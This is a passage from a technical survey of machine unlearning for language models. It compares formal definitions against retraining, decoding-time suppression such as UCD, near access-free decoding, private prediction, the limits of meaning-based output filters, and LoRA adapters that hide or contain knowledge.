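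They also show that retraining can reveal a deleted record. Suppose a model is the sum of its records, and the records are either −2, −1 and 2 or −2, 1 and 2. The published sum is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion, and if it is positive, everyone with a positive record does. Recomputing the sum from the remaining records gives 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Someone who sees only the new sum but knows how people react can tell whether the deleted records included −1 or 1. This leak occurs even though the recomputation is exact, because people's deletion requests depended on the earlier sum.

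### Treating a chatbot as the published version

The publishing function of Neel and colleagues turns one set of weights into another. Applying it to a chatbot takes some interpretation, because the operator publishes only answers. Chourasia and Shah's framework comes closer to this case, because it lets the operator publish a model's predictions on an outside dataset. A chat interface goes beyond this, because users choose each question after seeing earlier answers.

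On this reading, a decoding-time system's original weights and any helper models and stored answers are secret state. The system could meet the ordinary definition of unlearning if its answers were indistinguishable from a retrained model's. It could not meet the perfect definition, because the operator needs the original weights to produce each new answer.

The choice of publishing function can determine whether a system meets the definition. If the interface gives the same refusal to every question, the system passes with ε and δ equal to 0, even if the operator never changed the weights. The definition applies the same publishing function to the updated and retrained models, so both give the same refusal. If the operator instead publishes the weights themselves, the definition compares them with retrained weights, and a method that left the original weights unchanged fails unless the forget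 set hardly affected training.

If the refusal counts as part of the unlearning method, a model that always refuses no longer passes trivially, because it is compared with a retrained model that answers normally. Chourasia and Shah similarly observe, at the level of weights, that returning a fixed, untrained model after every deletion request erases everything but fails definitions based on retraining. For a decoding-time method, the fair comparison is between the original model with its filters or helpers and a retrained model without them.

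### When UCD would match retraining exactly

Suriyakumar and colleagues use this comparison in the proposition that supports UCD, the method that steers a large model with a forget-trained and a clean helper. Let P be the large model's probability for a token and R the retrained reference's. Suppose that for every prompt and every possible next token,

log A_forget − log A_clean = m × (log P − log R),

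where m is a positive constant. In words, the forget set shifted both models' predictions in the same pattern, though perhaps by different amounts. UCD subtracts α times the left side from log P. If the operator sets α to 1/m, the result is

log P − (1/m) × m × (log P − log R) = log P − log P + log R = log R.

The system then gives every token exactly the probability that the retrained model would give it. The following numbers satisfy the condition.

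| | Lisbon | Porto | Braga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Retrained reference | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Forget-trained helper | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Clean helper | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The large model gives Lisbon four times the probability that the reference does, and each of the other towns a quarter. Between the helpers, the factors are 2 for Lisbon and 1/2 for the other towns. The logarithm of 2 is half the logarithm of 4, so m is 1/2 and α should be 2. UCD then divides Lisbon's probability of 0.8 by 2², giving 0.2, and multiplies each other town's 0.1 by 2², giving 0.4.

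If the match holds after every possible beginning of a text, it also holds for whole answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. No user could then tell the system from a retrained model, even with unlimited questions and access to the adjusted logits. But the equation contains only next-token probabilities, and the operator would still have the large model, which gives Lisbon a probability of 0.8.

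The condition is demanding because a single number has to relate the two models' shifts for every token in the vocabulary. In the earlier example of the novelist, the helpers changed Porto and Braga by the same factor, so no value of α could make Braga more likely than Porto. If the retrained model preferred Braga, UCD could not reproduce it. The number must also stay the same across prompts, or the operator would need a different α for each. The condition holds when the helpers are the original and retrained large models and α is 1, but UCD is meant to avoid retraining the large model.

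Suriyakumar and colleagues expect UCD to remain effective if the ratio between the two shifts merely stays within limits. They don't prove how close the result would be, and it could be far off. For example, the limits could be 0.5 and 2, with an α of 1, and the large model could give a token 20 times the probability that the reference gives it. Before rescaling, UCD would then give that token about 4.5 times the reference's probability at one limit and one-twentieth of it at the other.

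### Definitions that concern only outputs

Several definitions compare only models' outputs. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) calls a procedure exact if, for each input, the unlearned and retrained models' outputs have the same distribution. It also restates the certificate of Guo and colleagues in terms of outputs, which makes it weaker. Suppose half of all retrained models answer "yes" to two paraphrases of a question and the other half answer "no" to both. An unlearned system that flips a coin for each paraphrase has the same output distribution on each one, but it contradicts itself half the time, which a retrained model never does.

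Definitions based on test sets are weaker still. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) requires identical output distributions on the data used for evaluation. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) requires the average distance between the two models' predictions on a test set to stay below a limit. An average can hide a failure to unlearn. If 1% of test prompts concern the forget set, a system could be completely wrong on those and still have an average distance of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

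*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025), by contrast, notes that the traditional definition ignores information stored outside the unlearned model, and extends the guarantee to everything an attacker could find in the system after a deletion. The table shows how UCD would fare under each approach if its proportionality condition held perfectly and the forget set had noticeably affected the original weights.

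| Definition | What must match | UCD at its best |
|---|---|---|
| Ginart and colleagues | The model and its stored metadata | Fails |
| Guo and colleagues | The model, within ε and δ | Fails |
| Neel and colleagues, ordinary | Whatever the operator publishes | Passes if the operator publishes only answers |
| Neel and colleagues, "perfect" | Whatever the operator publishes, with no secret state | Fails |
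| Mercuri and colleagues | The output for each input | Passes |
| *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* | Everything stored in the system | Fails |

### Can anyone check?

A clear definition of unlearning may still be impossible to verify from the finished model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that different datasets can produce identical weights. At each training step, the program usually takes a batch of examples, averages the changes that each would make to the weights, and applies the average. Different batches can have nearly the same average, so an operator with a log of the training run can find each batch that contained the deleted record and replace it in the log with a batch that lacks the record but has almost the same effect. The weights stay the same, but the log now describes a plausible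 training run that never used the record. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

Forging gets easier as batches get larger, because averages over many examples vary less. Thudi and colleagues prove that an operator who can choose the batch size and collect unlimited new data can extend almost any dataset to one they can forge using entirely different data, to within any error above zero. An auditor has to tolerate some error, since different hardware rounds numbers differently. In experiments on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues used batches of 1,000 images and forged single training steps with errors of about 0.000001. They call these results initial, and the results don't show how easily someone could forge the training of a large language model.

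Thudi and colleagues conclude that definitions based on weights are wrong, and that an operator can support a claim of unlearning only by letting outsiders audit the procedure. Their argument does defeat the claim that a model has unlearned a record because its weights *could* have arisen without it. It seems less damaging to the definition of Ginart and colleagues, which fixes the training procedure and compares distributions, because hand-picking batches to imitate a deleted record is a different procedure. Thudi and colleagues reply that an operator could also adjust how often each batch comes up until the distributions match, but this changes the procedure as well. So the definition can still hold, although nobody can check whether a model meets it by examining one set of weights. For example, the clustering algorithm's centers may stay the same when the operator deletes a record, and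 they would also stay the same if the operator ignored the request. Thudi and colleagues add that certified methods also need an audit to establish that the operator actually ran the certified algorithm.

The argument also applies to anyone who infers a model's history from its answers. When a system gives the invented author's name as "Leyla Qasimova", the operator may have retrained the model, run UCD, or written a rule for that one question. But a claim that is only about answers doesn't depend on history, so a tester with a retrained reference can check it by seeing whether the two systems' answers match.

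Testers usually have no retrained model to compare against. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) proposes a definition that auditors can check using only the released model and the original data. The definition limits how well the model's outputs can be used to distinguish the retained data alone from the retained and forgotten data together. Xu and Strohmer prove that a model that meets this limit and remains useful enough is similar to a retrained model. The certificate covers only the released object that the auditor examines, so an audit of a chatbot's answers would not certify the weights kept behind the interface.

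### Which of these deserves the name

In an ICML 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues propose reserving "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with success measured against retraining. They would use other words for other aims, such as "suppression" for making certain outputs unlikely, "editing" for replacing one fact with another, and "alignment" for teaching a model to refuse. They object that papers often promise to delete data but report only that the model stopped giving certain answers.

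They classify UCD as an external filter, but their general definition doesn't clearly exclude it. The definition lets researchers measure the distance from a retrained model either between parameters or in "behavior space", for instance with a fixed set of prompts and a fixed decoding rule. If UCD's condition held, its distance in behavior space would be zero. The definition also requires unlearning to return an updated model, which does exclude UCD. But an operator could answer that the large model and its helpers together are the updated model, and users would have no way to show otherwise.

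Yoon and colleagues recommend tests that are harder to get around. These check whether further training restores the forgotten material when it would not do so in a retrained model. Because the tests examine more than behavior at the interface, a system that keeps its original weights has no obvious way to pass them.

There are still good reasons to define unlearning by behavior. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) reports that unlearned models with similar weights can behave very differently from each other and from the retrained model. Some people also object mainly to what strangers can read. Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding information is "often sufficient" when the goal is only to control outputs, but they object to treating it as proof of deletion.

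They also answer the complaint that retraining a large model is too expensive to serve as a standard. Researchers can instead compare with a substitute, such as the last version of the model saved before it saw the forget set, provided they explain what the substitute leaves out. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors added qualifiers like "data" or "behavior" and tied each to a specific guarantee. This compromise seems workable, because a developer of UCD could then claim behavior unlearning for a named interface and set of prompts without suggesting that anything had been removed from the weights.

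In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) reject the priority that Yoon and colleagues give to retraining. They think closeness to a retrained model's parameters poorly reflects what users care about, and would instead judge unlearning by statistical guarantees about outputs. An operator offering such a guarantee would have to specify which outputs are unacceptable and how often they may still appear.

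## What can be proved about outputs alone

Some decoding methods come with a mathematical proof about their outputs. Such a proof can hold even if the weights still contain everything the model learned from the forget set, because it concerns only the text the system outputs. Its value depends on which texts it covers and how many questions a user may ask.

### Blocking exact strings

A decoder can guarantee that a given string never appears by checking every continuation against a stored list. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built one such decoder, MemFree, to stop models from reciting their training text (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). Whenever the model proposes a token, the program looks up the ten-token sequence it would complete. If that sequence is on the list, the program sets the token's probability to zero and picks another.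 No listed sequence can ever appear, because the program always blocks the token that would complete it.

The list is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports a sequence as listed when it isn't but never misses one that is. In the experiments, the filter for 800 gigabytes of training text took up 1.6 gigabytes and held only sequences that occurred at least ten times. Listing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The guarantee didn't extend to rarer sequences, such as those in a private letter that occurred once.

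Near-copies are a bigger problem. Changing one token in ten can be enough to satisfy MemFree, and a reader would still recognize the passage. Ippolito and colleagues found that models made such changes on their own, for instance by altering punctuation or misspelling a word. This is unsurprising because the second most likely token is often a close equivalent of the first. They also found that the filter in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, let memorized code through when the request was in a different style. When they repeated an earlier study of memorization and counted close matches as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as many memorized passages, though they warn that their similarity score misses some near-copies and flags some passages that aren't near-copies.

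Exact matching works better for short secrets that lose their value when altered. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), checking each reply against a fixed set of known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense eventually failed. The check gives the same result for the same reply, however a user has manipulated the model. An operator could protect a phone number this way if the list includes every form the number might take. The check would protect a biography much less effectively, because a model can retell it in other words.

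Only a ban gives a string a probability of exactly zero. A finite adjustment to the logits, such as UCD's, can make a string extremely rare but can't exclude it.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare probabilities instead of keeping a list. For each copyrighted work C in the training data, they assume a "safe" model that had no access to C. A system is *k*-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every possible output y,

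P(y given x) ≤ 2^k × S(y given x),

where P is the system's probability and S is the safe model's. The number *k* is in bits. If it is 0, the two models must give identical probabilities. Each further bit doubles the limit, so 10 bits allow a factor of 1,024.

The same limit applies to any set of outputs, including the set of all close copies of C, so applying it doesn't require a list of paraphrases. If the safe model would produce a close copy by chance one time in a billion, a system with a *k* of 10 produces one at most about one time in a million.

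A model retrained without C would be a natural choice of safe model, and with that choice near access-freeness resembles approximate unlearning, which is defined using ε and δ. But near access-freeness limits only increases in probability, and it applies to one answer to one prompt at a time.

Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead divide the training data into two halves so that each work appears in only one of them, and train a model on each half. For any work, the model trained on the half without it is safe. To generate text, the system takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible output and rescales these to add up to 1.

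Suppose that the first model has memorized passage A and the second has memorized passage B, and that they agree about all other continuations.

| | Passage A | Passage B | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| Second model | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| Divided by their total, 0.501 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Each model recites its passage half the time, but the combined system recites either one only about once in 500 answers. Dividing by 0.501 roughly doubles each probability, so *k* is about 1.

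The bound is much weaker when the models disagree more. Suppose that for another prompt, the first model gives passage A a probability of 0.998, the second gives 0.998 to some ordinary continuation, and all other probabilities are 0.001. The smaller value is then 0.001 in all three columns, and rescaling turns each into one third. The system therefore recites passage A a third of the time. This doesn't violate the theorem, because *k* for this prompt is about 8.4 bits and 2^8.4 is about 333.

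### How large is an acceptable k?

A value of *k* is hard to interpret without knowing how unlikely the copy would be under the safe model. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models with 350 million weights each on separate parts of a web dataset and combined them token by token. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either one alone. The average *k* was 0.228 bits per token, about 7% of the 3.225-bit entropy.

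For a passage of 100 tokens, this adds up to about 23 bits, a factor of 7 million. But a safe model would typically give a particular passage of that length a probability of around 2^−322, so the combined probability would be only about 2^−300. Vyas and colleagues call this reading crude because it assumes that *k* stays near its average. That assumption is weakest for memorized passages, to which one model gives a high probability and the other doesn't.

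Vyas and colleagues also describe CP-k, which draws a complete output from a model trained on all the data and rejects it if that model assigns it more than 2^k times the probability that a safe model does. Rejecting some outputs raises the probability of the rest, so if the system accepts a fraction *v* of its drafts, the final bound is *k* + log₂(1/*v*) bits. In an image experiment, they added many copies of two pictures to the training data and set *k* to 500. The system rejected 3.5% of its drafts, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied either picture. They estimate the chance of generating a particular image by accident at about 2^−7680, which is still negligible when multiplied by 2^500.

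None of this removes anything from the models. In the example above, the first model still has passage A memorized. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their system may contain "a full description of the underlying training data".

### Newer decoding methods with bounds

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies near access-freeness to existing large models. It pairs a "risky" model, such as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, with a safe model called TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion weights and was trained only on openly licensed text. The user sets a budget *K* for the whole answer, and the program uses it when choosing each token.

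1. Compute both models' probabilities for the next token.
2. Work out how much of the budget is available at this step, including anything left over from earlier steps.
3. Among all distributions whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within that amount, find the one closest to the risky model's. It is always a weighted geometric mean of the two.
4. Sample a token and subtract the divergence from the budget.

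The divergences of the steps add up to the divergence of the whole answer, which therefore stays within *K*. If the prompt already looks like a memorized passage, the program starts with a smaller budget. On passages from 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model. With the two models named above, generation took 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone.

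KL divergence is an average, so this guarantee is weaker than a limit on every output. Suppose *K* is 10 bits and the safe model gives a certain page a probability of 2^−300. A limit on every output would keep the system's probability for the page at or below 2^−290. A limit on the average would let the system recite the page in about one answer out of 30, because an excess of 300 bits in one answer out of 30 averages 10 bits. He and colleagues show that their method can also work with the stricter measure.

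*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) introduces GapVeil, an unlearning method that resembles CP-k. The original model drafts an answer, and the program compares the log-probabilities that the original model and an unlearned version of it assign to that answer. If the average difference per token is above a threshold, the program rejects the draft. Accepted answers follow the original model's distribution exactly, restricted to answers that pass. If one draft in 50 passes, the program needs 50 drafts on average, and hardly any pass for questions about the forget set. The program therefore also bans the content words of rejected drafts from later drafts. This makes the method practical, but accepted answers no longer follow the restricted distribution exactly.

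The full GapVeil procedure raised the average scores for both forgetting and retention from about 0.75 to about 0.90 when added to eleven unlearning methods on TOFU. Its proof is less informative than that of CP-k, whose comparison model never saw the protected work, because GapVeil's comparison model comes from an unlearning method that may not have removed everything. Averaging over tokens can also hide a leaked name. In a 50-token answer, a difference of 10 at one token and none elsewhere gives an average of 0.2.

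*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee of the kind Alkhatib and colleagues ask for. A verifier scores each answer, and the method guarantees that an answer reaches the required score with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is averaged over test questions and calibration examples, so if α is 0.05 and users ask equally often about 20 people who want their data forgotten, the system could fail on every question about one of them and still meet the guarantee. Conformal methods also normally assume that later questions resemble the calibration questions, but a user trying to extract something has no reason to ask similar questions.

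### Many questions

Near access-freeness limits what one answer can reveal, but people usually ask more than one question. Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a near access-free system can still reveal its entire training data across multiple answers.

The proof uses artificial systems. Suppose the training data is a text of 1,000 characters, stored as 8,000 bits, and the safe model answers every question with a coin flip. The system answers question number *i* with the *i*-th bit of the text. It gives that answer with probability 1, while the safe model gives it with probability one half, so *k* is 1. After 8,000 questions, the user has the whole text. A smaller *k* only slows this down, because the system can favor the correct bit slightly and the user can find it by repeating each question and taking the majority answer.

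Cohen also proves that the two-model algorithm can fail on a single prompt. The training procedure in this proof attaches a lookup table to each model, so that a prompt describing the ideas of a work returns the work. Given such a prompt, the model trained on the work gives it a probability of 1 and every other output a probability of 0. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is then 0 for every other output, so rescaling gives the work a probability of 1 as long as the other model gives it a nonzero probability. This is an extreme version of the passage A example, and like that example, it doesn't violate the theorem, which allows a huge *k* for such a prompt.

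No developer would train a model in these ways, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may protect well in many practical settings. But such models can meet the definition, so meeting it isn't enough to rule out copying.

Cohen's alternative covers everything a user does with the model. It compares the real model with a hypothetical "clean room", where the same user works with a model trained without a given copyrighted work or anything derived from it. If the user's chance of copying in the clean room is at most β, the chance with the real model should be at most some small κ. Differentially private training guarantees this if no two training items derive from the same copyrighted work. Without the small allowance δ, κ is about e^ε × N × β, where N is the number of copyrighted works in the data.

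With an ε of 5 and 200,000 works, keeping the chance of copying below 10% requires a β of about 3 in a billion. (Cohen's text gives one in a million, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the theorem guarantees very little at this size. Cohen considers it more practical for datasets of tens of thousands of items. The theorem also requires private training, so its protection covers the weights as well as the answers. Decoding alone doesn't provide this protection.

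### Private prediction and its budget

In *private prediction*, an operator makes a model's answers private without training a private model. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, consider services, such as a credit bureau's, that let customers query a model but never see it. Earlier attacks on commercial prediction services had shown that answers alone can reveal whether a person's record was in the training data, so hiding the model isn't enough. Their definition requires the whole sequence of questions and answers to be differentially private, even if the user chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The parameters ε and δ limit how much one training record can change the probability of a whole conversation.

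The basic method divides the training records among many ordinary models. Each model's prediction counts as one vote, and the program picks an answer at random, with higher probability for answers with more votes. A person's record is used to train only one model, so it can change only one vote.

For example, 100 models might vote, 90 for Lisbon and 10 for Porto, with no other answers possible. One standard rule chooses each answer with probability proportional to e^(εn/2), where *n* is the answer's number of votes and ε is the privacy loss for that question. The program then answers Lisbon about 98% of the time if ε is 0.1, but only about 60% of the time if ε is 0.01.

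Privacy losses add up across questions. If the operator allows a total ε of 1, it can answer 10 questions at 0.1 each with good accuracy, or 100 questions at 0.01 each with answers that are often wrong. After that, it has to stop answering or accept a larger total.

A language model makes a separate prediction for every token. If a single reply of 200 tokens uses the entire budget of 1, each token gets 0.005, and the vote of 90 to 10 produces Lisbon only about 55% of the time. By simple addition, 1,000 predictions at 0.01 each have a total ε of 10. A standard theorem reduces this to about 1.8 if the operator accepts a δ of one in a million, but 1,000 tokens are still only a few replies.

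*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes systems such as SubMix and PMixED, which mix the predictions of models trained on private data with those of a public model. If the total privacy budget is fixed, each token's share shrinks as the text gets longer, so the mixture has to move closer to the public model's predictions, and a long text comes mostly from that model. *DP-Fusion* (2025) protects sensitive passages in a prompt rather than training data. If these passages fall into *m* groups, the large model has to run *m* + 1 times for every token.

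Private prediction meets an output-based definition of unlearning almost automatically. When a woman asks an operator to delete her record, the answers given within the privacy budget are already nearly the same as they would have been without it. But one of the 100 models was trained on her record in the ordinary way and may have memorized it, so the models must be kept secret. Removing her influence from them takes comparatively little compute, since the operator has to retrain only that one model. The protection weakens if the same information appears in several parts of the data. A phone number in the training data of ten models can change ten votes, which multiplies the ε for each answer by ten.

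### Filtering by meaning

Blocking an idea however it is worded requires a filter that judges meaning, and most of the theorems about such filters show what they can't do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with computer programs. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though checking what programs do is hard in practice too.

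Their second theorem covers text of limited length and rests on three assumptions. The first is that the model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes. The second is that the user may be able to reverse a transformation that the filter can't. The third is that a transformed version of a forbidden text is equally forbidden if the recipient can reverse the transformation. Any permitted text could then be a transformed version of a forbidden one, and a filter that checks only the output can't detect this. The filter must therefore either permit everything or forbid everything.

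The first assumption can fail because models make mistakes, as Glukhov and colleagues note, though outside tools can correct some of them. The third seems more questionable. If a code turns the word "yes" into a private letter, anyone who has the code already has the letter, so a model that outputs "yes" has revealed nothing. The theorem does rule out a filter that determines meaning with certainty from the output alone, but it doesn't establish how often an actual filter will fail. Glukhov and colleagues point out that an operator can still get certainty by restricting the model to a list of approved outputs, though this makes the model much less useful.

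*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on what a filter can do in a reasonable amount of time. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that can be created quickly but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Under this assumption, for every language model there is a second model, about equally fast, and a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. The result also covers efficient filters that run longer than the model. Neither the filter nor the model has access to the standard of harm while the system is running, though both may have received examples beforehand.

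The proof constructs the second model and the standard of harm together, so it doesn't show that any existing model behaves this way. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) notes that an exact filter may exist even when no efficient one does. Ball and colleagues also prove that, for some models, no filter that sees only the prompt and runs much faster than the model can recognize every harmful prompt. The theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so it doesn't directly apply to GUARD, whose classifier reads the large model's activations.

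Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful outputs are easy to recognize. Their theorem therefore doesn't prevent a filter from blocking one known phone number. It is more relevant to suppressing an ability, such as writing scam emails, where a harmful output can look much like a harmless one.

Experiments also suggest that filters that judge meaning still let some harmful outputs through. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) gave several kinds of filters increasing amounts of computation. The estimated rate of harmful outputs fell at first but leveled off above zero for every model and type of filter. A better filter might lower that level, but an operator relying on it can promise only the failure rate measured on the kinds of prompts the operator has tested.

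## Adapters that hide knowledge and adapters that contain it

An operator can train an adapter to stop a model from using knowledge it already has, or can put new knowledge in an adapter so that the knowledge is easy to remove later. The model can use the suppressed knowledge again once the first kind of adapter is discarded, whereas discarding the second kind deletes the knowledge it holds. A user who sees only text may not be able to tell which kind is in use.

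### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. A layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

Wx + (α/r) × BAx.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small, often 8 or 16, and α is a fixed scaling factor unrelated to the α in UCD. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* that A usually starts with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

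A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 weights each, and together they have 0.8% as many weights as the full matrix. The low rank also limits what the adapter can do. Ax contains only 16 numbers, so the adapter responds to 16 combinations of the 4,096 inputs, and the input can vary in 4,080 other directions without changing the adapter's output.

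Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, which are scores for Lisbon and Porto. W has the rows (4, 1) and (1, 3). If the input for a question about the novelist's birthplace is (1, 0), W gives Lisbon a score of 4 and Porto a score of 1. If B is the column (−4, 0), A is the row (1, 0) and the scaling factor is 1, the adapter subtracts 4 from Lisbon's score, so Lisbon scores 0 and Porto still scores 1. An unrelated question with the input (0, 1) gets scores of 1 and 3 with or without the adapter.

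The operator can store W and the adapter separately, or merge them into one matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 3). Separate adapters are easy to swap, while merging avoids extra computation when the model runs. The choice also matters for unlearning.

| | Where the model learned the content | What the operator keeps | Effect of discarding the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing adapter | Base model | W and the adapter | The content returns |
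| Merged suppressing adapter | Base model | Only the sum | Nothing left to discard |
| Containing adapter | Adapter | W and the adapter | The content is gone |

### Hiding what the base model knows

In *LUNE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a LoRA adapter on false or contradictory answers. To make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, they train it to answer "The capital of France is Lyon" or "The capital of France is not Paris". They write that their loss makes these answers less likely, but the formula makes them more likely, as the method requires. The second answer hardly conceals the fact, since a reader can guess why the model mentions Paris.

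The adapter has between 0.1% and 1% as many weights as the model. Liu and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks, using models with 7 billion weights. Depending on the benchmark, 88.5% to 91.8% of the prompts no longer produced the target answer. For paraphrased prompts, the figure was 79.4% to 83.9%, so at least 16% still produced the answer.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell from the model's outputs whether an item was in the training data. The attacker was right only 17% to 19% of the time, which Liu and colleagues count as good privacy. But if half the test items were training items, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and reversing the attacker's answers would be right more than 80% of the time. A model trained to contradict a fact may therefore reveal that it once knew the fact.

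These tests ran with the adapter attached. Removing it restores the original model, which Liu and colleagues present as an advantage because it allows "future reuse or rollback". Their stated goal is a model that behaves as if it had trained only on the retained data, and nothing in that data would lead a model to keep answering "Lyon".

Several later methods have the same property. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) multiplies activations by a trainable matrix instead of adding BA, and notes that removing this matrix restores the original computation. *ALTER* (2026) uses LoRA to preserve over 90% of a model's usefulness, compared with 47.8% to 83.6% for competing methods. *BLADE* (2026) stayed stable over four successive removal requests on MUSE's news articles, while the strongest competitor collapsed.

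A suppressing adapter can also fail while it is attached, even without an attacker. To save memory, operators often round weights to 4 bits, which allows at most 16 different values. *DurableUn* (2026) simulated this by rounding each adapter weight to the nearest multiple of one-seventh of the largest weight in its row. If the largest weight is 0.7, for example, 0.04 becomes 0. On TOFU, rounding brought back forgotten answers but hardly changed accuracy on the retain set. The method that forgot best before rounding was also the most fragile, by a factor of 18.9.

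### Training an adapter to imitate suppression

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, try to turn run-time suppression into something more lasting. Their method, ERUF, targets everything a model knows about a named person.

1. Give the model prompts about the person and prompts about other people, and compare the average activations. The difference is the person's "signature".
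2. Insert small modules called capsules. When an activation points strongly enough in the direction of the signature, a capsule weakens that component and leaves the rest alone.
3. Each time a capsule acts, save the prompt, the suppressed answer and the model's original answer.
4. Train one LoRA adapter to prefer the suppressed answers, with additional penalties for the person's name. The capsules can then come out.

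Mahmood and colleagues point out that capsules do not permanently change the weights. But neither does a separate adapter, which the operator can also switch off.

With the adapter attached, the method works fairly well. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a Llama model with 8 billion weights using nicknames, descriptions, other languages and pressure to answer. The share of attacks that recovered information about the person fell from 63.9% to 20.2%, although it was still about a third for foreign-language prompts and for pressure. Three of the four competing methods did worse than the untouched model, so beating them isn't very informative. On the task of unlearning 10% of TOFU, ERUF's value on the statistical test was 0.99, and its utility matched the original model's. It also suppressed information about some related musicians who weren't unlearning targets.

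Mahmood and colleagues tested whether the model had merely stopped naming the person by measuring the probability of words associated with the person during the first ten tokens of an answer. This probability fell to about 5% of its original value in the 8-billion-weight model, but tripled in a 3-billion-weight Llama, even though that model never named the person. They treat the measure as a proxy for what is active inside the model, but it seems closer to what someone with access to the logits would see, since they calculate it from token probabilities.

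Mahmood and colleagues also compared the activations directly and found that those for the forgotten people had shifted more than those for unrelated prompts. These shifts also depend on the adapter. They accept that extreme fine-tuning might recover more, and they present their results "not as a formal guarantee of irreversible deletion".

### Merging the adapter into the weights

Someone who receives only a merged model has no adapter to detach. In the tiny example, merging removes the answer, because a single 4 in the matrix held it and that 4 is now a 0. In a real model with many layers, an adapter can lower an answer's probability by canceling a signal late in the computation while earlier layers still produce it. A low-rank adapter also leaves most directions in each matrix unchanged, but it may have changed exactly the ones the knowledge depended on, so only an experiment can show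 whether the knowledge survives.

Merging also accomplishes little if other people have the original weights. When the base is an open-weight model, anyone can download W. They can also subtract it from the merged matrix to recover BA, which shows what the operator changed.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tests whether unlearning trained through LoRA survives 4-bit rounding. An ordinary weight update can spread many tiny changes over the whole model, and rounding can undo them because a changed weight may round to the same value as the original. On MUSE, LoRA generally made the results less sensitive to rounding, though results can be stable and still poor. The scores below are the post-rounding results for gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set.

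| | Verbatim copying | Knowledge of forget set | Traces (0 is ideal) | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter books | 0.0 | 26.4 | −3.8 | 53.2 |
| News articles | 40.2 | 48.2 | −99.8 | 44.8 |

The same low-rank recipe hid nearly all detectable influence of the books, with a trace score close to ideal, but left most of the influence of the news articles in place, with a score that was almost the worst possible. The model still knew far too much about the news articles, on which the retrained reference in the GUARD experiments scored 20.8 for copying and 33.1 for knowledge.

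The result doesn't contradict *DurableUn*, which rounded the adapter's own weights. *DurableUn* itself notes that a merged model behaves differently under rounding.

### Putting the data in its own module

Suppose a hospital starts with a base model that never saw its records, and trains a separate adapter on each department's records. If it then deletes the cardiology adapter, it has the base model and the other adapters, which is what it would have had without any cardiology records. This meets the exact definition of unlearning for everything the hospital stores, so the hospital doesn't need to hide the weights.

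The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the base model never trained on the data, that no information leaked between modules, and that no copies survive elsewhere.

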